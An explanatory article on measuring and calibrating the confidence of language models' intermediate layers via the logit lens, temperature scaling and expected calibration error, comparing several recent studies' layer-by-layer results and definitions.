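# Calibrating the confidence of a language model's intermediate layers with temperature scaling

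## Layers, confidence and calibration: the basic ideas

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Its vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can output, commonly has 50,000 entries or more. For each prediction, the network passes the text so far through a stack of layers once (a forward pass) and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The largest of these probabilities is a natural measure of the model's confidence in its prediction.

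With a little arithmetic, researchers can turn the intermediate computation at any earlier layer, such as layer 12, into a prediction with its own confidence. That confidence is often misleading. A layer might give its top token a probability of 0.9 across a set of questions where that token is right only 60 per cent of the time. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy, and temperature scaling is a simple way to improve it because it adjusts only one number.

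### From text to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers with perhaps a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer then uses these vectors to compute an output for each token, which it adds to that token's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer consists of attention, which moves information from one token's stream to another's, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each token's stream separately.

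In symbols, with h_l for the residual stream at layer l and F_l for what that layer contributes, the update is

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Each layer only adds to the stream, so the vector halfway up has the same length and general form as the vector at the top. To predict the next token, the model uses the stream at the last position of the text.

The model turns the final vector into scores in two steps. First, the final normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale. One version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a scale and a shift learned in training. Many recent models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square instead. (Below, LayerNorm refers to whichever of the two a model uses.) Second, the model multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding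 matrix, W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each row gives one raw score, called a logit.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps between logits. Doubling the gaps, so that the logits are 4, 2 and 0, raises the top probability to about 0.87. The confidence of a prediction therefore depends on how widely the logits are spread, and the spread can be too wide or too narrow even when the right token has the highest logit.

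### The logit lens

In ordinary use the normalisation and the unembedding matrix come in once, after the last layer. The logit lens applies them at an intermediate layer as well:

z_l = W_U LayerNorm(h_l)

p_l = softmax(z_l)

Here z_l holds the logits at layer l and p_l the resulting probabilities. The method needs no training, since both the normalisation and the matrix come from the model itself. It is also cheap. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, point out that a single forward pass supplies h_l for every layer, and that the read-out at the top reproduces the model's real output. (A read-out is any procedure that turns a hidden state, the vector inside the network at some layer, into probabilities over candidate answers. The logit lens is one of several.)

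The technique comes from a 2020 blog post by a writer who uses the name nostalgebraist. The post applied the unembedding matrix to the hidden states of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the resulting predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, later wrote down what the procedure amounts to. Starting from layer l, the model's actual output is

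logits = W_U LayerNorm(h_l + the contributions of all remaining layers)

and the logit lens sets those remaining contributions to zero. At layer 20 of a 32-layer model, it gives the prediction the model would make if the last 12 layers added nothing.

That hypothetical does not always give a sensible answer. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens did reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. In BLOOM and in a small model called OPT 125M, the top token at more than half the layers was often the input token itself, which is rarely a plausible continuation. Even read-outs that look reasonable need some care. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to such methods for non-experts, explains that the lens picks up information present at a layer but does not establish that the model uses it. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

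Top-one confidence at layer l is the largest entry of p_l:

c_l = max p_l

If the toy logits of 2, 1 and 0 came from layer 20, that layer's prediction would be the first token and its top-one confidence would be 0.67. This definition doesn't specify which tokens to include. Singh and colleagues asked models to label news articles as real or fake by answering A or B, and in the middle layers the top token over the whole vocabulary was often an ordinary word rather than A or B. A confidence of 0.67 in such a word would give very little information about the article.

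Although a model already gives a probability at its final layer, some researchers look at the intermediate layers to learn how an answer forms. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, followed predictions through four models with a trained variant of the logit lens. On multiple-choice tasks, the valid options usually rose to the top ranks within the first half of the layers, and the choice between them came in the second half. Other researchers hope to flag likely errors. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, built a detector of wrong answers from the entropy of each layer's read-out, which measures how widely the probability is spread. A third use is early exit, which saves computation by stopping the forward pass at an intermediate layer once confidence there passes a threshold. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) credits Schuster and colleagues with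 establishing this approach in 2022 for encoder-decoder models.

It is less settled how early the layers can reveal an error. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, scored how well the hidden state aligned with the predicted token's row of the unembedding matrix, a measure related to top-one confidence but not identical to it. On grade-school maths problems, a small Llama model's correct and incorrect outputs differed on this score one and two layers before the last, though the difference was clearest at the last layer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined a harder kind of error, wrong answers that a model gives confidently and repeats when sampled again. For these errors, the top token settled on the final one only after about 85 per cent of the depth. Before that, the probabilities were diffuse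 and the top token matched the final one less than a quarter of the time. If that holds generally, a monitor that reads only the first two thirds of a network would have little information about these errors, which are the most important to catch.

The exact size of the confidence matters for early exit, though it may not matter much for studying how answers form. *SpecBound* (Wen and Feng, 2026) describes the usual rule, which exits at the first layer where top-one confidence reaches a preset threshold, and reports that shallow layers often reach such thresholds with wrong tokens. A threshold of 0.9 implies a known error rate only if predictions made with 0.9 confidence are right about 90% of the time.

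### Calibration and the reliability diagram

The standard definition comes from work on image and document classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p between 0 and 1,

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p

Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. If only 65 are, the model is overconfident at that level, and if 90 are, it is underconfident. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A single wrong prediction at 0.8 is not evidence of miscalibration, since one in five such predictions should be wrong.

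The same definition applies to a layer. For each question in a set with known answers, one records the top token and top-one confidence at layer l, then compares the confidences with the share of top tokens that are right. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, made this comparison at every layer of several open models, mainly on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects.

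Good calibration doesn't imply good predictions. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall frequency of the event, yet is perfectly calibrated. Similarly, on four-option questions with the right answer in a random position, a layer that ignored the question and always picked A with confidence 0.25 would be calibrated. A more accurate network can also be less well calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network from the 1990s with a 110-layer one on a set of images in 100 classes. The deeper network classified more images correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy.

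A reliability diagram shows such gaps. Hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence, so we group them into bins, for instance 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. The diagram plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means overconfidence and a point above it underconfidence, and the vertical distance to the diagonal is the size of the error. For example, a bin with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7 lies 0.2 below the diagonal.

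The diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may represent half the data or only three predictions.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number and takes the bin sizes into account:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

B_m is the m-th bin, n_m is the number of predictions in it, and n is the total number of predictions. acc(B_m) is the share of correct predictions in the bin, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. So ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size.

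Take 100 predictions from some layer. Sixty have confidence 0.9, and 70 per cent of these are correct. The other forty have confidence 0.5, and 60 per cent of these are correct. The first bin has a gap of 0.2 and a weight of 0.6, the second a gap of 0.1 and a weight of 0.4:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16

On average, confidence differs from accuracy by 16 percentage points. The layer is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. Over all 100 predictions, the average confidence is 0.74 and the accuracy is 0.66, a difference of only 0.08, because the two errors partly cancel. They don't cancel across bins in ECE because the vertical bars in the formula drop the sign of each gap. This also means that ECE doesn't show the direction of the errors. An ECE of 0.16 could come from overconfidence, underconfidence or, as here, a mixture.

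Before any correction, Guo and colleagues found ECEs between 0.04 and 0.10 for most of their classifiers. The 110-layer network on the 100-class images was worse, at 0.165. For the final layer of LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, Singh and colleagues report 0.016 on one collection of unaltered news articles and 0.173 on a harder one. The same network can look almost perfectly calibrated or badly calibrated depending on the questions, so an ECE describes a model on a particular dataset. It also depends on the binning (Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, Singh and colleagues 10), which is one of several weaknesses of the measure.

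### Temperature

Temperature scaling works on the spread of the logits. It divides all of them by one positive number T before the softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

For a layer's read-out, z is z_l. Setting T = 1 changes nothing. A T above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and lowers top-one confidence, and a T below 1 does the opposite. The toy logits of 2, 1 and 0, which gave a top probability of 0.67 at T = 1, give 0.51 at T = 2 and 0.87 at T = 0.5. The probabilities of all candidates approach equality as T grows without limit, and the top candidate's probability approaches 1 as T approaches zero.

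Since T is positive, temperature scaling never changes the order of the candidates. The top token and the accuracy stay the same, so any improvement in calibration has to come from changes in confidence. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 is equivalent, which is useful when only the probabilities are available.

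The word temperature has two uses in work on language models, which are easy to confuse because they share a formula. In calibration, researchers estimate T from a calibration set of held-out examples with known answers. They choose the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood, which penalises low probability on the correct answer. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same one-parameter adjustment to test whether a set of probability forecasts was calibrated. The forecasts passed the test if the best-fitting adjustment left them unchanged.

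In text generation, by contrast, a user or developer sets T by hand. The model draws its next token at random from the final layer's probabilities, and a higher T gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Each drawn token becomes part of the text and affects every later prediction, so this temperature changes what the model writes. Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature always increases uncertainty in a single classification, but dispute the common claim that it makes generated text more diverse.

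A temperature fitted to a layer's read-out changes only the probabilities that the researcher reads off. The residual stream passes to the next layer unchanged, so this temperature does not affect the generated text. A chatbot might therefore sample its replies at T = 0.7 while a researcher reads its layer 20 at T = 2.5, and the two values would be unrelated.

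## Which confidence is measured, and what counts as correct

Two researchers can report confidences of 0.05 and 0.67 for the same layer-20 hidden state on the same question without either making a mistake. "The confidence of layer 20" is ambiguous until they specify the read-out, the candidate set (the tokens over which the probabilities sum to 1), the token whose probability they report, and the target (the answer they score that token against).

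The read-out produces the logits, so everything else depends on it. The logit lens applies the model's own last steps to the hidden state. A learned translator, such as the tuned lens, first passes the hidden state through a map trained for that layer. A trained head gives the layer its own unembedding matrix. Wen and Feng used trained heads to speed up text generation. They froze the rest of the model and trained one head per intermediate layer on 68,000 conversations, which took about two hours on four GPUs.

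Each of these read-outs gives different logits, and therefore a different confidence, for the same vector. Joshi and colleagues chose the logit lens because it needs no extra training and so, they argue, better reflects the model's own confidence. Trained heads may indeed learn patterns that the later layers never use. But the logit lens isn't neutral either, because it applies the final matrix to vectors that the matrix was not trained on.

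Whether the lens normalises the hidden state can also affect the measured confidence. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, a study of calibration in more than 100 languages, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the logits as the unembedding matrix times the hidden state, with no normalisation. The formula may just leave out a normalisation step that they applied. If they applied none, the logits grow with the length of the hidden vector, and a layer with a longer vector will tend to look more confident for that reason alone.

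### One layer, five numbers

Suppose the model is given a question with options A to D, and the logit lens at layer 20 assigns a probability of 0.30 to " the", 0.20 to B, 0.05 to A, 0.03 to C and 0.02 to D. The remaining 0.40 is spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. The final layer's answer is A.

Over the whole vocabulary, the top token is " the" and the top-one confidence is 0.30. If only the four letters count, the top token is B. The letters' probabilities add up to 0.30, so rescaling them to sum to 1 gives B a confidence of 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. One could also pick B but keep its original probability of 0.20. A researcher who cares about the answer the model actually gives would use the probability of A, which is 0.05 before rescaling and 0.17 after it.

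| Token | Candidate set | Confidence | If the true answer is A | If the true answer is B | Matches the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " the" | whole vocabulary | 0.30 | wrong | wrong | no |
| B | options, rescaled | 0.67 | wrong | right | no |
| B | options, not rescaled | 0.20 | wrong | right | no |
| A | whole vocabulary | 0.05 | right | wrong | yes |
| A | options, rescaled | 0.17 | right | wrong | yes |

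The three columns on the right show how the choice of target affects whether a prediction counts as correct. If the true answer is B, the prediction made with 0.67 confidence is correct, but a researcher who scores agreement with the final layer would count it as wrong.

### The whole vocabulary or only the options

The two candidate sets are related by a single quantity, the total probability that the layer gives to the options. Call it M_l. If p_l(i) is the probability of option i over the whole vocabulary at layer l, its restricted probability is

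q_l(i) = p_l(i) / M_l, where M_l = Σ_j p_l(j), summed over the options

Applying softmax to the options' logits alone gives the same result. In the example, M is 0.30. The two definitions nearly agree when M is close to 1 but can differ greatly when M is small. With M at 0.001, for example, option B could have a restricted confidence of 0.9 although the layer gives it a probability of only 0.0009. Whole-vocabulary confidence measures how likely the model would be to output an option next if the layer's read-out were the model's output. Restricted confidence measures how strongly the layer favours one option over the others, even if it gives the options little total probability.

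Restriction also sets a minimum for top-one confidence, because the largest of four probabilities that sum to 1 is at least 0.25, and the largest of two is at least 0.5.

Singh and colleagues computed both versions for their real-or-fake news question. At the final layer, the main results differed by at most about 0.05. On unaltered articles, the Llama model's ECE was 0.016 over the whole vocabulary and 0.021 over the two answer letters, while a Mistral model's roughly doubled, from 0.048 to 0.101. Some small effects changed sign. Rewriting the articles in a sober style appeared to improve the Llama model's calibration slightly under one definition (a change in ECE of −0.016) and to worsen it slightly under the other (+0.007). Singh and colleagues base no claim on this effect.

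This agreement is reassuring only for the last layer, where M ought to be near 1 because the prompt ends where a letter should come next. The differences could be much larger in the middle layers, but Singh and colleagues report no comparison there.

The choice of candidate set also explains an apparent conflict between two papers. In the body of their paper, Joshi and colleagues define the prediction as the top token over the whole vocabulary. Yet the accuracy they report for Phi-2, a 32-layer model from Microsoft, sits near 25 per cent until about layer 22, which is what guessing among four options would give. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, a layer with no answer yet should almost never name the right letter. Singh and colleagues did use the whole vocabulary, and their early accuracy was near zero, again until about layer 22 in the 32-layer models. (A layer whose top token was always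 the letter A would also score 25 per cent, but it is hard to see why that would hold for twenty layers in a row.)

In their appendix, Joshi and colleagues describe reading the probabilities of the option letters and treating those as the model's distribution over the choices. That fits the 25 per cent, so their curves very probably come from the options alone. Singh and colleagues measure confidence over the whole vocabulary and call this faithful to the earlier paper. It matches the definition in the body of that paper, but probably not the procedure behind the curves, and the two papers' early-layer results are not comparable.

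Joshi and colleagues don't state whether they rescaled the four options' probabilities to sum to 1, which matters a good deal for the early layers. If a layer spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, its accuracy is 25 per cent either way. With rescaling, each option gets 0.25, so ECE is about zero and the layer looks well calibrated. Without rescaling, the chosen option keeps a probability of 0.00002, so ECE is about 0.25 and the layer looks badly underconfident.

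Their results on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, weakly suggest that they did not rescale. They found underconfidence, especially in the earlier layers. With two options, rescaled confidence can't fall below 0.5, and accuracy in the early layers should be somewhere near 0.5, so there would be little room for underconfidence.

A similar puzzle arises in Zhou and colleagues, who normalise over the vocabulary in the main text but over the four option letters in the appendix. They report an average final-layer confidence of 0.232 for a Llama model on Chinese questions and 0.240 on Japanese ones. These averages can't come from probabilities rescaled over four options, because the largest of those would always be at least 0.25. The model answered 43 per cent of the Japanese questions correctly, so it looks strongly underconfident. Some of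 that gap may simply be probability assigned to tokens other than the four letters, which rescaling would redistribute among the letters.

Many vocabularies have separate tokens for the letter A with and without a leading space, so a read-out that uses only one of them misses any probability assigned to the other. Publishing M for every layer alongside the restricted confidence would resolve most of these questions, and it requires no extra computation.

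### Whose answer, and correct by what standard

Joshi and colleagues take the answer with the highest probability at each layer and compare it with the true answer. This measures how often the network would be right if it stopped at that layer, and whether its confidence would match its accuracy. It is the natural choice for studying how an answer forms. Both accuracy and confidence can change from one layer to the next, so a rise in ECE may come from either.

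Zhou and colleagues instead take the final layer's answer, look up the probability that an earlier layer gives it, and check whether the final answer is true. In the example, layer 20's confidence would be 0.05 (or 0.17), even though layer 20 gives B the highest probability. They use this measure because a user sees only the final answer, so a useful warning has to be about the final answer, and an intermediate layer is of interest as a second gauge of that answer.

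With this definition, accuracy is the same at every layer because the answer being scored never changes, so ECE varies between layers only when confidence does. The imaginary layer with its probability spread over 50,000 tokens would give the final answer almost no probability when confidence is measured over the whole vocabulary. The Llama model in their study answered 61 per cent of English questions correctly, so the layer's ECE would be about 0.61. Joshi and colleagues' definition would give the same layer an ECE of about 0 or 0.25 on four-option questions, depending on rescaling. Because the definitions differ, two studies of similar Llama models can report quite different ECE curves without contradicting each other.

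The number that Zhou and colleagues track is top-one confidence only at the final layer. At earlier layers, it can be lower than the probability of several other options. A layer could be well calibrated about its own predictions but a poor predictor of the final answer, or the reverse.

Work on early exit often compares a layer's prediction with the full model's choice, so it needs no true answer. Wen and Feng check whether the full model would have chosen the same top token as a layer's trained head. If so, the early token stands, and the generated text is identical to what the full model would have written. One of their examples is a blog post about travelling in Hawaii, which has no single true next word. When they describe shallow layers as confident in incorrect tokens, they mean tokens that differ from the full model's choice.

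A token can therefore count as correct in this work even when it is factually wrong. If the final layer would name the wrong city as Australia's capital and layer 20 already ranks that city first, exiting at layer 20 counts as a success. This standard is reasonable for saving computation, where the aim is to lose nothing compared with running the full model, but it is poor for catching errors.

A layer's rate of agreement with the final layer can differ greatly from its accuracy. Suppose a layer agrees with the final layer on 90 of 100 questions, and the final layer is right on 60. The layer could be right on all ten of the questions where they disagree or wrong on all ten, so it is right on between 50 and 70 questions in total. If its average confidence is 0.9, it may be perfectly calibrated for agreement, but it is overconfident by 20 to 40 percentage points when measured against the correct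 answers. The best-fitting temperature for this layer will therefore depend on which target is used.

### Why the questions are nearly always multiple-choice

Studies that measure calibration layer by layer mostly use multiple-choice questions. The main reasons, according to Joshi and colleagues, are that a single-token answer from a fixed list is either right or wrong, works directly with standard measures such as ECE, and requires no random sampling. With free text, as Zhou and colleagues point out, researchers have to approximate correctness by counting overlapping words or asking another language model to judge. These methods often disagree, sometimes enough to reverse a conclusion. A one-token answer also leaves only one position at which to read each layer.

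When the answers are lettered options, models often favour A whatever the question. To counter this, Joshi and colleagues shuffled the options, and Singh and colleagues randomised whether A stood for real or fake news, keeping the same assignment for an article and its rewritten versions.

A more awkward problem is that the letters are only labels. If option B is Paris, an intermediate layer may well give a high probability to the word Paris before it gives one to the letter B, and a measure based on letters would miss this. On a smaller set of questions, Zhou and colleagues instead scored the full text of each option by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, then applied softmax to the four totals. The model was still more accurate and better calibrated in English than in other languages. This method has its own bias against long options, because each extra token lowers the total.

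A longer answer has a probability for each token, and researchers must decide how to combine them. In a written solution of 200 tokens, for example, 199 might have a probability of 0.99 each, while the number that decides the result has a probability of 0.1. The product of all the probabilities is about 0.01. The geometric mean, a common choice because it doesn't automatically shrink with length, is 0.98. Neither is a sensible estimate of the chance that the solution is right, and the one doubtful step barely affects the geometric mean.

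Zhou and colleagues tried two such combinations on school maths problems that a Llama model solved in writing: the geometric mean, and the average gap between the two most probable tokens at each position. The choice changed which layer looked best calibrated. In English it was the final layer by the geometric mean, with an ECE of 15.4 per cent, and layer 29 of 32 by the average gap, with 11.9 per cent. In Bengali it was layer 30 by one and layer 23 by the other. They had at most 250 problems per language, and they picked each best layer on the same problems for which they report its error, so the exact layers shouldn't be taken too seriously. (They also used two methods that ask the model about its own confidence. Those need a new prompt, and have no natural counterpart at an intermediate layer.)

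The standard for correctness also becomes looser. For open-ended factual questions, Zhou and colleagues accepted a reply if it contained a listed answer or was contained in one. By that rule, "It is not Paris" counts as correct when the answer is Paris. The maths problems were easier to mark because only the final number had to match, but a solution that reached it through faulty steps also counted as correct.

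Longer text also makes it harder to say what an intermediate layer's own answer would be. On a multiple-choice question, it is the option the layer ranks first. In a generated paragraph, however, the earlier words all come from the final layer, so layer 20's top token at position 50 continues text that layer 20 might never have produced. One can still measure the probability that layer 20 assigns to the finished paragraph, following Zhou and colleagues, but finding layer 20's own answer would require letting it write the whole paragraph.

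## How calibration changes from layer to layer

On MMLU, a language model's answers usually stop improving some way before the last layer, while its confidence keeps changing until the end. Joshi and colleagues document this in most detail for Phi-2 on the benchmark's 3,018 science and mathematics questions. They applied the logit lens after each of the model's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and drew a reliability diagram for each of the last twelve. These are the values for nine of those layers:

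| Layer | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.214 | 0.917 | 0.703 |
| 22 | 0.215 | 0.963 | 0.748 |
| 23 | 0.322 | 0.759 | 0.437 |
| 24 | 0.398 | 0.744 | 0.346 |
| 26 | 0.436 | 0.725 | 0.289 |
| 28 | 0.442 | 0.772 | 0.330 |
| 29 | 0.439 | 0.716 | 0.277 |
| 30 | 0.452 | 0.676 | 0.224 |
| 31 | 0.446 | 0.504 | 0.059 |

Accuracy starts to climb after layer 22 and barely moves from layer 26 on. ECE drops steeply while accuracy climbs, rises a little between layers 26 and 28, and then drops again. Joshi and colleagues call this last stretch a confidence correction phase, because the answers have settled and only the confidence is still changing.

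At every layer in the table, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy to within about 0.001. This happens only if practically every bin is overconfident, since underconfident bins would push ECE above the difference. Between layers 26 and 28, ECE therefore rose mainly because confidence rose by 4.7 percentage points, while accuracy rose by only 0.6. Between layers 28 and 31, ECE fell mainly because confidence fell by 26.8 points, while accuracy rose by 0.4.

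The peak at layer 28 is only local, since ECE was more than twice as high at layers 20 to 22. It is also small. ECE rose about 4 points from layer 26 to layer 28, then fell 27 points. More than half of that fall (16.5 points) came in the last layer, which removed most of the remaining error. Phi-2 was overconfident at all twelve layers, although the phrase "correction phase" could suggest a model that starts out well calibrated, becomes overconfident and recovers.

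The small rise also calls for some caution because Joshi and colleagues report two different ECEs for Phi-2's final layer on the humanities questions, 0.035 in one figure and 0.085 in another. The accuracies differ slightly too, so the two figures probably come from different runs. This difference in ECE is larger than the whole rise from layer 26 to layer 28 on the science questions. The fall afterwards is far too large for such a difference to explain.

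### The same curve in other models

The other three models in the study also have 32 layers. Joshi and colleagues describe their curves by the layers at which each change begins and ends:

| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy levels off | ECE rises | ECE falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 | 25 or 26 | 26–28 | 29–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | 16 or 17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
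| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |

ECE falls at the end in all four. Llama-3-8B's final ECE is between 0.016 and 0.028 on the four groups of MMLU subjects, and Mistral-7B's is 0.026 on science and 0.056 on humanities.

Accuracy levels off at very different depths, from layer 17 in Llama-3-8B to layer 27 in Llama-2-7B, yet ECE starts to fall at layer 28 or 29 in every model. The fall therefore seems to depend on how close a layer is to the output, and much less on how long ago the answer settled. The order of events varies too. In Llama-3-8B, about eight layers separate the end of the rise in accuracy from the start of the rise in ECE. In Llama-2-7B, ECE rises while accuracy is still climbing, so the overconfidence there doesn't wait for the answer to settle. (Each model has one set of ranges for all four subject groups, so a difference of a single layer means little.)

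### Other tasks

The pattern is harder to find outside MMLU. Joshi and colleagues also tested grammatical acceptability (CoLA), plausible causes and effects (COPA), the sentiment of film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), with roughly 800 to 1,100 two-option questions each. Phi-2's accuracy on these tasks rose gradually from layer 22 to about layer 28. When accuracy is still rising, ECE may fall only because accuracy has moved closer to the model's confidence.

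Calibration was noisy across layers on CoLA and COPA but improved steadily on Rotten Tomatoes, with no distinct correction. On TruthfulQA, confidence was often too low. Llama-3-8B did poorly on every task except COPA, where the late correction appeared again.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the correction phase is clearest on tests of knowledge and hard to isolate on tests of reasoning. But their evidence about reasoning is limited, because grammar and sentiment tasks require little of it. The four datasets share an accuracy curve without a plateau. Joshi and colleagues also note that they tested only single-token answers, with no worked examples in the prompt, so their curves may not carry over to longer text.

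Singh and colleagues looked for the same curve in judgements of real and fake news. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and three collections of articles. PolitiFact covers politics, GossipCop covers celebrities, and LUN mixes trusted news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda. On the original articles, ECE rose in the upper layers and then fell in all nine pairings of model and dataset. The table shows where each pairing ended, with accuracy first and ECE second:

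| Model | LUN (1,500 articles) | PolitiFact (90) | GossipCop (1,584) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.869 / 0.016 | 0.744 / 0.120 | 0.596 / 0.173 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.773 / 0.048 | 0.744 / 0.075 | 0.585 / 0.176 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.887 / 0.070 | 0.767 / 0.182 | 0.623 / 0.289 |

A fall in ECE over the last layers doesn't guarantee that the final layer is well calibrated. Singh and colleagues suggest that the correction is less complete on harder tasks. Consistent with this, each model's final ECE is higher on the datasets where its accuracy is lower. Between models the relation reverses, as Qwen has both the highest accuracy and the highest ECE on all three datasets.

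Qwen's confidence appears to vary too little with difficulty. If all of its calibration error is overconfidence, its average confidence fell by only 5 points, from about 0.96 on LUN to 0.91 on GossipCop, while its accuracy fell by 26 points. The PolitiFact figures are imprecise because they come from only 90 articles. For example, the 95 per cent interval for Llama's accuracy runs from 0.65 to 0.82.

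The result is consistent across all nine pairings, but they are not independent tests, because they share three models and three sets of articles. Two of the models are also versions of ones that Joshi and colleagues had already measured. Both teams used the logit lens, so any distortion it introduces in the upper layers could appear in both sets of curves.

### Languages other than English

The main evidence that calibration doesn't simply improve towards the last layer comes from Zhou and colleagues. They compared layers in eight model families with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Aya, a model trained to cover many languages. They used 1,000 questions in each of 15 languages from MMMLU, a human translation of MMLU. In English, Llama's ECE fell steadily with depth to 0.046 at the last layer. In the other 14 languages, the last layer's ECE averaged 0.231,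 and for most languages a layer shortly before the last was better calibrated.

These better-calibrated layers are late in the network. The lowest ECEs occurred at layer 24 or later in Llama and at layer 26 or later in Aya, both of which have 32 layers. At layer 29, Llama's ECE was more than 0.13 lower than at the last layer in German and more than 0.16 lower in Hindi, but slightly higher in English. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, Zhou and colleagues likewise found better calibration than at the last layer only from layer 71 onwards for five western European languages.

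Picking the best of 32 layers after the fact would exaggerate its advantage. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues chose one layer per model on validation questions, using the average over all languages, and compared it with the last layer on separate test questions. Their second dataset was Belebele, a reading-comprehension test. They also reported two measures that don't use bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so higher is better. Each cell gives the last layer first and the chosen layer second:

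| Model and dataset | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMMLU | 0.224 → 0.143 | 0.230 → 0.228 | 0.641 → 0.714 |
| Llama 8B, Belebele | 0.177 → 0.137 | 0.204 → 0.183 | 0.690 → 0.713 |
| Aya 8B, MMMLU | 0.244 → 0.176 | 0.305 → 0.271 | 0.683 → 0.667 |
| Aya 8B, Belebele | 0.157 → 0.154 | 0.191 → 0.201 | 0.729 → 0.668 |
| Llama 70B, MMMLU | 0.235 → 0.163 | 0.221 → 0.161 | 0.652 → 0.846 |

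The evidence is strongest for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where all three measures improve a great deal. For Aya on Belebele, ECE hardly changes and the other two measures get worse.

The bin-free measures probably deserve more weight than ECE here, because one of the published ECE values is impossible. On Chinese questions, Llama was right 23.1 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 0.222 on right answers and 0.236 on wrong ones. ECE can't exceed the average distance between confidence and outcome, which in this case is

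0.231 × (1 − 0.222) + 0.769 × 0.236 = 0.361

Yet the reported ECE is 0.419. Zhou and colleagues notice that the value is odd and advise against interpreting calibration when accuracy is at or below chance. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't explain the value. Averaging the bins without weighting them by size could produce it. If the layer curves were calculated the same way, their exact minima are doubtful too.

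### Why a middle layer can come out best

A second reservation is that Zhou and colleagues score the final layer's answer at every depth, so only confidence varies between layers. An early layer typically gives that answer very little probability. If the last layer is overconfident, average confidence must rise past the accuracy somewhere between the two. ECE will tend to be low near that crossing, even if confidence there is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

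This explanation makes a prediction that their results on written maths problems can test. When confidence rises with depth, it should reach a low accuracy earlier than a high one, so languages in which the model is less accurate should have earlier best layers. With the average gap between the two most probable tokens as the measure of confidence, the results for Llama were:

| Language | Accuracy | ECE at last layer | Lowest ECE | Layer with lowest ECE |
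|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64% | 0.180 | 0.119 | 29 |
| German | 55% | 0.262 | 0.099 | 29 |
| Spanish | 55% | 0.267 | 0.060 | 29 |
| Russian | 53% | 0.303 | 0.082 | 30 |
| Japanese | 45% | 0.369 | 0.062 | 28 |
| French | 41% | 0.425 | 0.051 | 27 |
| Thai | 41% | 0.427 | 0.090 | 27 |
| Bengali | 18% | 0.660 | 0.016 | 23 |

The order is as predicted, except that Russian is one layer late. Bengali has both the lowest accuracy and the lowest ECE. The low ECE probably comes from layer 23 having a confidence of around 0.18 for nearly everything, rather than from its being especially good at Bengali maths.

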